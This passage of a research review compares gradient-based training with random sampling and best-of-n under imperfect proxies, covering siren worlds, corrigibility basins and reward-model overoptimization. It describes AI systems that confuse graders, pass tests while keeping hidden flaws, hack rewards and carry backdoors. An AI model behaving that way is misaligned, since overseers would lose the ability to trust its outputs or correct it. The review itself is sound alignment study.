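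Such oversights may happen because people look for plans that are both normal and good, so a strange and worthless one never comes to mind. Forbidding the bad option once somebody spots it may not help much, because a close variant often has the next-highest score.

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a related case in 2022 against AI systems that look for the plan a grader rates highest, whether the grader is a person, a trained network or a formula. They relied on the optimiser's curse, which is that the best-rated of many options tends to be one whose rating is too high. Someone choosing between three research projects may pick slightly wrongly because of a bad mood. But a very capable system searching a huge space of plans would find the grader's worst mistakes, such as a sequence of actions that confuses the people grading it. Turner and Baker expect this even for goals as simple as planting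 flowers, because the weakness is in the grader.

### A few draws or every plan

The optimiser's curse alone doesn't make a long search harmful. Suppose the true value V and the error W of ordinary plans are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average true value of the best-scoring plan then keeps growing as the search draws more plans. This no longer holds if one plan in a million is a siren, which outscores every ordinary plan but has a true value of −1,000.

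| Plans drawn, keeping the highest score | Average true value if no siren turns up | Chance of choosing a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% |
| Every plan | – | 100% |

With sirens included, the average true value peaks at about 1.7 after a few hundred draws and is well below zero by 10,000. Armstrong described the same trade-off. He thought a search through a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to find a siren or marketing world, but also very unlikely to find a good one. He guessed that finding a good one might require searching at least a trillion worlds.

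Armstrong preferred to choose at random among worlds that people would judge acceptable. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable world, which Armstrong thought better than maximising over a random sample. He also suggested limiting the search to the results of, say, 25 real yes-or-no decisions. That gives about 33 million possible futures, which should be more likely to include an acceptable one than a random set of that size. The method fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI system that maximises the inspectors' approval.

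Armstrong describes a danger of exhaustive maximisation, and one of his remedies is to take a few random draws instead. Since both methods are non-local, his argument doesn't show that hill-climbing is safer than random sampling at the same score. In the table's landscape, any method that is run until it reaches a siren's score ends at a siren.

Local search avoids sirens only if it usually stops at lower-scoring solutions, which depends on the size of the sirens' basins. If no slopes lead to the sirens, a single climb ends at one only one time in a million. But a climber that restarts a million times and keeps its best result has a 63 per cent chance of ending at a siren, the same as the sampler, because the restarts make the search global. If slopes lead to the sirens from 1 per cent of starting points, a hundred climbs are enough to give that 63 per cent chance.

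When sirens are rare, the inequality behind quantilizers limits a sampler's risk of choosing one, but not a climber's. The available measurements don't favour the climber either. In the facilities landscapes of Daolio and colleagues, better solutions generally had wider basins, so if real proxies were similar, the highest-scoring siren would be one of the easiest peaks to reach. But an assignment problem is very different from planning for the future, so the result may not carry over.

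Turner and Baker doubt that sirens are rare among high-scoring plans. Persuading a grader directly might take a long series of precise actions. Writing a program that builds a superintelligent system to do the persuading might take fewer, and the remaining steps could then be anything. Suppose there are ten possible actions at each step and plans are 100 steps long. A trick that fixes 20 of the steps leaves 10⁸⁰ versions of the plan, while an honest method that fixes 30 leaves 10⁷⁰. A plan chosen at random from those two kinds would almost always use the trick. Turner and Baker therefore aren't reassured by random choice above a threshold or by quantilizers, unless someone can supply a base distribution that mostly contains good plans.

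Armstrong and his critics on this point disagree about volumes, on which a sampler's safety directly depends. If Turner and Baker are right, sampling is already dangerous and local search could be an improvement. To be safe, local search would still need good plans to have far larger basins relative to their volume than bad plans do, enough in the example to offset odds of ten billion to one.

Turner and Baker limit their argument to how a finished system chooses its plans, and exclude the use of a grader to train a network. Gradient descent moves locally through a network's weights, but the network it produces could still search globally through plans. The 2019 commenter ruled out that possibility by assuming that no inner optimisers appear.

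### A basin around corrigibility

The most influential claim that improvement by small steps leads towards safety is about AI systems that help to design their successors. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a system corrigible if it helps its overseers notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that such systems tend to become more corrigible over time, so corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction.

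An ordinary goal-directed system aims for successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any slight error in them. A corrigible system instead aims for successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may have only a rough idea of what those are, but it can tell that the overseer would like the idea to become more accurate, so many imperfect starting points lead to the same result. Christiano compares this process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

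He also thinks the ravine is fairly easy to get into. A system needs only a crude model of people to predict that someone who presses the off switch wants it to turn off, or that people don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with a system that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, where a slight difference in values would turn the two into adversaries.

A short calculation shows what the claim needs. Let e be a system's distance from full corrigibility, and suppose each redesign corrects half of the existing error but introduces one unit of new error, so that

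new e = e/2 + 1.

From a distance of 10, the system moves to 6, 4, and 3, and then approaches 2. If systems within a distance of 10 still accept correction, the process never leaves the basin. The basin is safe only as long as corrections outpace new mistakes. If each redesign introduces six units instead, a system that starts at 2 moves to 7, then 9.5, then 10.75, which is outside the basin.

Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would be disastrous. He says the task is to build systems whose likely successors stay in the ravine-like part of the landscape. He also sets aside the question of whether the learned predictor is reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests adversarial training for that problem. Much of the later criticism addresses these two reservations.

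The basin-to-volume rule needs some adjusting here, since each step goes from one AI system to the next and nobody starts from a random point. The relevant starting points are the systems engineers are likely to build first, so a broad basin helps if it contains most of them. A broad basin isn't necessarily safe, because a system that protects its goal has a basin around that goal too. One critic pointed out that a system with the wrong values would correct itself towards those values. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) discusses whether good values also have such a basin.

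### Flaws that testing can't find

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen expects repeated testing and redesign to remove the flaws that people can detect and then stop making progress while the most important flaws remain.

Gillen compares the task to building a new type of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but they can't observe what a storm does to a rusted ship, so they have to calculate the stresses and strengthen the parts in advance. In his comparison, the storm stands for an AI system that has helped to run ten large research projects, has improved itself and has thought hard about its own motives. He doesn't think anyone understands training well enough to do the equivalent calculations. The easiest way to remove bad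 behaviour is to train against examples of it, but this may teach the system to pass the tests without removing the cause.

In the calculation above, this means dividing the error into a visible part and a hidden part. If each redesign halves the visible error and leaves the hidden error unchanged, a system that starts with 8 units of visible error and 3 of hidden error has 1 unit of visible error and 3 of hidden error after three redesigns. It looks almost perfectly corrigible, but its hidden error hasn't shrunk because the floor of the ravine is level in that direction.

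Other critics have said that the number of directions is itself a problem, because a basin needs something to push the system back in every direction it might drift. If each direction independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be 37 per cent with 1,000 directions, but only about 0.005 per cent with 10,000. One reply was that the directions aren't independent and that training probably moves a system in only a few of them. Another writer guessed that the basin around human values, and probably the one around corrigibility, is very wide in some directions and very thin in others.

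Readers of Gillen's post asked why a system couldn't notice a problem as it arose and report it while it still wanted to help. He agreed that this could happen but thought most such changes would be sudden, as when a person thinks about a habit and immediately stops endorsing it. A reader answered that people often lose their religion in stages, with suspicions along the way, and Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy. Overseers have time to correct a system if its motives change gradually, but not if a sudden change takes it out of the basin.

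Gillen considers the iterative approach almost certain to fail. He bases this on working through possible designs and listing flaws that every available test would miss, an exercise he warns is hard to do without bias. The list is evidence about volume, because it suggests that many designs that look corrigible are not. It doesn't show how often training would arrive at each of them, which is the basin question. His point about training against examples is relevant to that question, but he gives no measurements.

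The objection also doesn't make local search worse than sampling. Someone who drew AI systems at random until one passed every test would have no more control over the hidden flaws than someone who improved a system step by step. If Gillen is right, the ravine doesn't protect against those flaws, and which method is safer depends on how training affects them.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal, and he expects almost-corrigible systems to help their creators improve them. According to Robert Wiblin's account of an interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed from the proposal, and no benchmarks, training runs or papers test it.

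## Random sampling and gradient descent in trained neural networks

The question in the 2019 reply was whether, in real problems, the first solution to reach a required score tends to be better when random sampling finds it than when gradient descent does. Machine-learning researchers have run a closely related test to learn why large neural networks do well on new data.

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in a huge number of ways, and some of the networks that fit them fail on anything else. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained small networks, with 2 to 20 hidden neurons, to classify 11 training points correctly and five test points wrongly. Ordinary training also fits the 11 points, but it doesn't normally produce networks like these. Perhaps gradient descent steers away from them, or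 perhaps they are so rare among the networks that fit that almost any method would miss them.

A procedure called guess and check can help distinguish between these explanations. It draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats until a network gets every example right. This is random sampling with fit to the training data as the proxy and accuracy on unseen data as the true value. If gradient descent also runs until the network makes no training errors, the two methods meet the same requirement, so their accuracies on unseen data can be compared.

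### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy a much larger volume than those that do badly. Guess and check returns a network from each group with probability proportional to the group's volume, so the hypothesis predicts that the networks it returns will usually do well on new data.

This alone implies nothing about gradient descent, which might favour regions of small volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe versions that cover training. In the one they find more realistic, the chance that training ends in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. In the terms of the 1,000-solution problem, every region then has the same ratio of basin to volume, so climbing and sampling are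 equally likely to give a bad result. In a stronger version, which they think is probably false for real networks, the chance that training ends at a particular weight setting depends only on the setting's loss and how likely it was before training.

### Sixteen handwritten digits

Chiang and colleagues tried two methods that use no gradients, guess and check and Pattern Search. With few training examples, both reached about the same accuracy on new data as stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a few examples. They concluded that good performance on new data doesn't depend strongly on the search method.

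Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the initial weights used for gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each of these weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which is a large range for such networks. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients are then tiny and training practically stops, even if some images are only just on the right side of the boundary between the classes.

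To test this, Peleg and Hein used 16 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 7 from MNIST. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, all of which classified the 16 pictures correctly. With weights between −1 and 1, average accuracy on unseen pictures was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, the average for gradient descent rose to 96.3 per cent.

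Guess and check did not benefit from the smaller weights, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the larger output. The scale of the starting weights therefore affects where gradient descent goes but not what random sampling finds, much as a new neighbour rule did in the 1,000-solution problem.

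Guess and check had an error rate of 17.2 per cent, and gradient descent 3.7 per cent. The formula for basins and volumes gives a basin-to-volume ratio about 5.4 times as high for networks that correctly classify a randomly chosen unseen picture as for networks that don't.

However, a perfect training result is only a threshold. Gradient descent overshoots it here, as the sampler did on the ladder, because it keeps lowering the loss after the last training error has gone. Comparing the methods at equal loss requires correcting for the scale of the weights, since scaling up any network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its classifications. Peleg and Hein divided the outputs by an estimate of the fastest rate at which they change as the picture changes. The result roughly measures how far each picture is from the boundary between the classes, a distance called the margin.

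By this measure, fully trained networks had much lower losses than sampled ones, which made a direct comparison practically impossible. Peleg and Hein therefore also looked at networks after a single pass through the training data, when their corrected losses were similar to those of sampled networks. Gradient descent was still more accurate at the same loss. It also improved nearly all the networks that guess and check had already accepted when they used those as starting points. So overshooting can't be the whole explanation, although the lower losses and larger margins of full training probably help.

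### Width, depth and a disputed correction

The choice of correction can reverse a conclusion. Chiang and colleagues had divided the outputs by a measure of the size of the weights. With this correction, wider networks from guess and check were more accurate at a given loss, but with Peleg and Hein's correction they were less accurate. Average accuracy, which needs no correction, stayed about the same as width increased, and so did the chance that a random network would fit the training data. Networks trained by gradient descent, by contrast, became more accurate as width increased.

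Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, and either lowered the accuracy of gradient descent or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein found these patterns in three kinds of network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent, because guess and check doesn't improve with width. They attribute the harm from depth to the networks themselves, but don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

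These results all come from training sets of at most 32 images with two classes. Labelling 32 such images by coin toss would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With 600 images and ten classes, random labels would all be right once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. Random networks don't behave exactly like random labels, but the number of networks that guess and check has to try rises in a similar way, so experiments with more data need another method.

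### A case where sampling provably fails

A mathematical proof can also avoid the computation that sampling requires. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that theorists often use. The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries.

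The hidden table has low rank, so its rows and columns follow a simple pattern. In a table of rank one, all nonzero rows are multiples of one another. If the top row is 0.2 and 0.4 and the bottom row begins with 0.4, the bottom row must be double the top one, so the missing entry is 0.8.

The network builds its own table W by multiplying d tables of weights together:

W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁.

The depth d is the number of tables, and the width k is the size of the inner tables. A non-linear function can also be applied between the multiplications. The training loss measures how badly W fits the known measurements, while the true value depends on measurements that the known ones don't determine. Guess and check stops once the training loss is below a fixed limit ε.

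Alexander and colleagues' first theorem covers functions such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, and also the case with no function in between. As the width grows without limit,

P(W is accurate elsewhere | W fits the training data) − P(W is accurate elsewhere) → 0.

In the limit of infinite width, a random network that fits the data is no more likely to be right on other inputs than one drawn without using the data. When the random weights follow a normal distribution, the difference in probability is at most a constant divided by √k, where k is the width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound.

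This happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent, normally distributed numbers. If a sampler draws 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the three known entries, the fourth is still as random as before. By contrast, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers the low-rank table closely with high probability, provided the network has depth two and no function between the tables, and the measurements are suitably spread out. Alexander and colleagues therefore describe their result as the first proof, to their knowledge, that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

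The second theorem shows that depth has the opposite effect. It assumes that the hidden table has rank one and that the random weights are scaled to keep the whole product at a fixed size. Under these assumptions, the chance that a table from guess and check fits the training data but is badly wrong elsewhere is at most a constant divided by d. Each multiplication by a random table stretches some directions more than others, and the differences build up. If one direction were stretched twice as much as another each time, it would be 1,024 times as long after ten multiplications. Nearly all very deep products are therefore close to rank one, so a draw with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the known places will probably have something near 0.8 in the fourth.

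Experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems, but neither theorem is directly about ordinary networks. The theorems leave their constants unspecified and assume different weight distributions. The first also fixes ε before the width grows, so guess and check might still work at any given width with a stricter limit.

Both theorems show that the result depends on how well a search method's biases match the true solution. If the missing entry were −0.5, the bias toward low rank would lead gradient descent to the wrong answer every time, while the sampler in a wide network would occasionally come close. This corresponds to swapping the labels in the 1,000-solution problem.

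### Counting networks instead of drawing them

A group of physicists and engineers measured volumes with methods from statistical mechanics, a field that also has to count states that random sampling almost never finds. In that field, the logarithm of a volume is called entropy. Their first study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), used a small network to classify points on spirals. Among the networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high accuracy on new points, and this accuracy increased with depth.

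*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks. At a low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did better on new data than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and similar methods. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that this advantage was stronger in narrower networks and, in one task, disappeared when the network was wide enough.

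These results favour the sampler, unlike Peleg and Hein's. A follow-up found that the most common networks had a larger advantage in cases of grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient descent can trap such a network at weights that fit the training data but fail on new data, much as cooling a liquid too quickly traps it in a disordered glass. Of the experiments on trained networks here, this is the closest to the commenter's first problem, in which good solutions are plentiful but hill-climbing ends at bad ones.

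### The Wang–Landau method

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. They studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, and volume can be measured by counting settings. They aimed to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images correctly and have an accuracy of Q on the test images.

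A network with about 76,000 weights has too many possible settings to check them all, so they used the Wang–Landau method. It starts with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q) and a factor f of about 2.718, then walks through the possible networks as follows.

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. Calculate the new network's training and test accuracies, A′ and Q′.
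3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, stay at the old network.
4. Record a visit to the current pair of accuracies, and multiply its estimate of g by f.

Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, the record of visits resets to zero, f is replaced by its square root, and the walk continues. The changes to g shrink as this repeats, and the calculation ends when f is almost exactly 1.

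Suppose 1,000 networks have one pair of accuracies and ten have another. A walk that accepted every move would visit the first pair about 100 times as often as the second. But each visit to a pair raises the estimate of how many networks have it, which makes later moves to that pair less likely. The visits even out when the first estimate is 100 times the second, which is the true ratio.

Although the walk takes local steps, the finished counts describe independent random draws, so they show what a sampler would find with the infinite computing power that the 2019 commenter gave it. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks in parallel, each confined to part of the range of accuracies, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours and nearly 970 million steps per walk. Even so, they counted only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies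 in a ten-percentage-point band containing the peak.

### From 30 images to 600

The experiments used three networks. The base network had one convolutional layer, which scans the image for small patterns, followed by two ordinary layers. A deeper network had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many units in its hidden layer. Each learned to sort images into ten classes, using either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures.

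The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the base, deeper and wider networks, in that order. For random sampling, it gives the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. The number of these networks falls so steeply on either side of that accuracy that one drawn at random would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

| Dataset and number of training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all images at once | Stochastic gradient descent |
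|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 29.5 / 30.9 | 58.7 / 55.2 / 59.5 | 55.9 / 46.2 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 70.5 / 68.7 | 83.2 / 78.8 / 84.1 | 78.3 / 77.0 / 83.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 72.9 / 77.1 | 88.5 / 85.5 / 89.0 | 81.7 / 80.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 32.4 / 33.4 | 58.8 / 53.6 / 61.2 | 56.3 / 49.9 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 61.5 / 62.0 | 76.5 / 72.8 / 77.5 | 69.4 / 67.6 / 76.9 |
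| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 65.6 / 68.1 | 76.4 / 71.0 / 79.6 | 75.7 / 72.4 / 79.8 |

Both forms of gradient descent beat random sampling in every case. Their average lead was 25 percentage points with 30 images, 12 with 300 and just under 10 with 600. All 12 leads shrank between 30 and 300 images, but four grew again between 300 and 600. Some of these changes may be noise, because repeated runs of gradient descent often differed by several points.

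Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that typical networks fitting the training data become nearly as good as trained ones as data accumulate. The narrowing gap in percentage points supports this, but it somewhat overstates how far random sampling catches up, because any gap must shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. Error counts support the conclusion less clearly. For the base network on MNIST with 30 training images, gradient descent on all of them made 58 per cent as many errors as random sampling. With 600 images, it made only 46 per cent as many, so its relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio rose from 60 to 72 per cent, so the advantage shrank.

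The amount of data may not fully explain the disagreement between the earlier studies. Random sampling often matched or beat gradient descent in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which Pakman and colleagues class as having a lot of data. But in the networks with binary weights, random sampling was still 5 to 14 points behind with 600 images, the largest training set Pakman and colleagues tested. The type and size of the network probably matter too. Widening the network made random sampling slightly more accurate in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons and made little difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments. In Alexander and colleagues' theorem, it reduced random sampling's accuracy to chance.

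### The odds of drawing a language model

These networks are all much smaller than modern language models, and guess and check is far too slow to find even a small language model. Scherlis and Belrose considered Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the chance that weights drawn at random from its starting distribution would produce a network that behaved almost exactly like the trained one. The chance was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

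To estimate the volume of the region around the trained weights, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and measure how far the weights can move in each before the model's output probabilities change by more than a small amount. Most of the volume comes from a few directions in which the weights can move much farther than in the rest, so a simple average is usually far too small. They improve the estimate by favouring flatter directions, which they identify from information that common training methods already collect. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

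One in 10 to the power of 360 million is about 1.2 billion bits of optimisation in Garrabrant's units, within the range of thousands to trillions that the 2019 respondent guessed for image classifiers. This figure is better read as a rough upper limit, because the method tends to underestimate volumes. Many networks that behave differently from Pythia may also predict text equally well, which would make the model's score easier to match than its behaviour.

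Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit its training images but do badly on a separate set. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger volume for much of the training. They attribute this to the poisoning slowing its learning, since its loss was worse on every set of images. The poisoned network's volume fell below the ordinary network's only around step 30,000, when its loss on the separate set also diverged sharply from its loss on other unseen images.

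### From accuracy to safety

Most of the direct comparisons on the question in the 2019 reply go against Garrabrant's suspicion. Among networks that fit the training data equally well, those found by gradient descent usually did better on new data than those found by random sampling. The main exceptions are the work of Yang and colleagues and the study of grokking.

But a network can be accurate on images like those in its training set without being safe. The classifiers for the two spheres passed millions of random tests, yet a gradient search found errors close to ordinary points. An accuracy test also wouldn't detect faulty labels. If people trained a robot on examples that rewarded breaking the vase, a network that broke vases in new rooms would count as a success, whichever method had found it.

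Gradient descent's shrinking lead is also a poor guide to proxies such as human approval. Training accuracy is a proxy for test accuracy, and its error falls with more images from the same source. More ratings from the same people would improve a model of their approval, but they wouldn't remove the difference between what people approve of and what is good for them.

Another difficulty is that these experiments report average or most common accuracies, whereas safety may depend on rare failures. The limit on a sampler's risk covers rare failures, but if acceptable language models are even roughly as rare as Pythia's estimated volume suggests, the limit is useless unless the unsafe ones are far rarer.

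Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, scheming and other hidden behaviour. The poisoned classifier gives some support for this, since its bad behaviour reduced its volume even on images that had not been used to poison it. A small volume would make such a network unlikely under random sampling, and some arguments about scheming start from estimates of this kind. But it would not show how often gradient descent produces such a network. For that, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the basin, which is the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour.

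## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Although finding a good language model by drawing weights at random is infeasible, researchers can easily sample responses from a trained model. They can therefore optimise the same imperfect score by sampling and by training, and compare the results.

The score usually comes from a reward model, a network that takes a request and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, so the number predicts what people would prefer. Best-of-n draws n responses to a request from the language model and returns the one with the highest reward, leaving the language model unchanged. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's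 weights in many small steps, so that high-reward responses become more likely. It is a local search over weights rather than texts.

### A second reward model as the true value

Measuring the true value of responses takes thousands of human judgements, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion weights, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score, which neither method used.

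With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score typically rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gold scores were better when the proxies were larger or trained on more labelled pairs. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues first compared the two methods by how far each had moved the model's responses from where they started. Their measure was the KL divergence. To calculate it, draw a response from the optimised model, divide its new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average over many responses. If every response became twice as likely or disappeared, the KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n it is

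KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score R, with the starting model's average set to zero:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later harm, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 draws and returns to zero with about 24 million. The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, then successfully used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

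Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce both the gain and the harm. Each training step starts from the previous step's model, so KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n. Training can also raise KL by changing a model's responses in ways that affect neither score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

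### Comparing at the same proxy score

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a slightly higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

This is close to Garrabrant's matched comparison, with the gold score as V and the proxy score as U. The main difference is that Garrabrant compared individual points within a narrow band of scores, while these curves compare averages. Two sets of responses can have the same average proxy score but very different spreads.

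If drawing more responses in best-of-n lowers the average gold score, the proxy must have scored some of the starting model's worse responses above better ones before any training against it. This is because, for a given request, drawing more responses doesn't change the expected gold score at each proxy score.

Theory gives a reason to expect similar curves. Developers often train for high reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the standard solution to this problem, in which the new probability of a response x is proportional to

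(old probability of x) × e^(λU(x)),

where a smaller penalty means a larger λ. The second factor depends on x only through its score, just as in best-of-n. For a given request, a perfect optimiser of this kind would show no difference from sampling in Garrabrant's test. Any difference must come from the actual training process, in which a step that makes one response more likely also affects others that depend on the same weights. Gao and colleagues trained mostly without the penalty, but they found that adding it affected the gold score much as stopping early did.

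In the designed problem with two hills, climbing gave unsafe solutions about 99.9 per cent of the time and sampling 50 per cent. Gao and colleagues' averages show a far smaller gap, and the method that does better changes as optimisation proceeds. This is evidence against local search being much worse in general, but only for average quality, which a rare, disastrous type of response would barely change. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have shared blind spots, and Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

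*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) repeats the best-of-n half of the experiment with newer models and up to 405 draws. Of the three reward models compared, the standard type gave the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores.

### How often best-of-n can return a rare response

Best-of-n can only return a response it has sampled. If a type of response has probability p in a single draw, the chance that n draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. For example, if one response in a million is dangerous, best-of-100 returns a dangerous one at most once in 10,000 requests on average, even if the reward model gives it the highest possible score.

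Jessica Taylor's quantilizer turns this idea into a decision rule. A quantilizer built from a language model could draw 1,000 responses, keep the ten with the highest reward and return one of those ten at random. If the model produces a type of response with probability p, the quantilizer returns that type with probability at most 100p. Best-of-100 has the same limit and needs a tenth as many draws, but its response has a higher reward than 99.0 per cent of ordinary draws on average, compared with 99.5 per cent for the quantilizer.

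Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If training comes across a one-in-a-million response with a high reward, or something that leads towards it, repeated steps can turn it into the model's usual response. Limiting the KL divergence gives some protection, but much less than the same limit does under best-of-n. A one-in-a-million type of response can appear half the time at a KL divergence of only about 6.2. Best-of-n reaches that divergence with about 1,360 draws, and returns the rare type at most 0.14 per cent of the time.

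The limit helps only while n is well below 1/p. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens beyond that point when a safety filter removes the responses it flags as unsafe and best-of-n then picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. If 1 per cent of all draws are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the result is unsafe about 63 per cent of the time with 100 draws and 99 per cent with 500.

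They also tested real models on 714 harmful requests, with up to 256 responses each. A separate classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe. With one reward model, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1 per cent with a single draw to 13.4 per cent with 256. With another reward model and the same responses, filter and safety labels, it fell to 6.8 per cent. In both cases, 1.6 per cent of results were unsafe because no safe response had passed the filter. The difference between the two reward models came from how they ranked safe responses against unsafe ones. More draws may therefore make sampling more or less safe, depending on the reward model.

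### Finding the number of draws that does harm

Khalaf and colleagues tried to predict how true reward changes as n grows. They describe four possible patterns: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. They call the peak in the second pattern the hacking threshold.

They state a theorem that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once. This can't be right in full generality. Let u be the share of ordinary responses that a response beats on the proxy, and suppose its true reward is

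u − u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰.

The average true reward then rises from 0.41 with one draw to 0.53 with three, falls to 0.18 with 200, and then rises towards 0.20. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as u increases. That is plausible for a proxy that is wrong only at its highest scores, but it needs checking before anyone assumes a single peak.

Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one request and made the proxy run opposite to the true reward among the responses it scored highest. They compared ordinary best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random but favours high scores, with a setting that controls how strongly. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent of responses, soft best-of-n gave about 10 per cent more true reward when n was around 50 or more. They also trained small proxies on labels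 from a gold model, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong in some runs. When the gold score rose and then fell, choosing the right n or the right setting for soft best-of-n avoided the fall. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best to pick a response at random.

Finding the right setting requires true scores for a sample of responses. The benefit may also be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that soft selection helped only modestly in tests on robot-control models with 75 candidate actions at a time, and that no single level of softness was best for both safety and task success.

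### Where the scoring error lies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses examples to show why neither the method nor how far it moves from the start determines the harm. The examples are exact calculations on a few outputs, and the paper reports no new experiments with language models.

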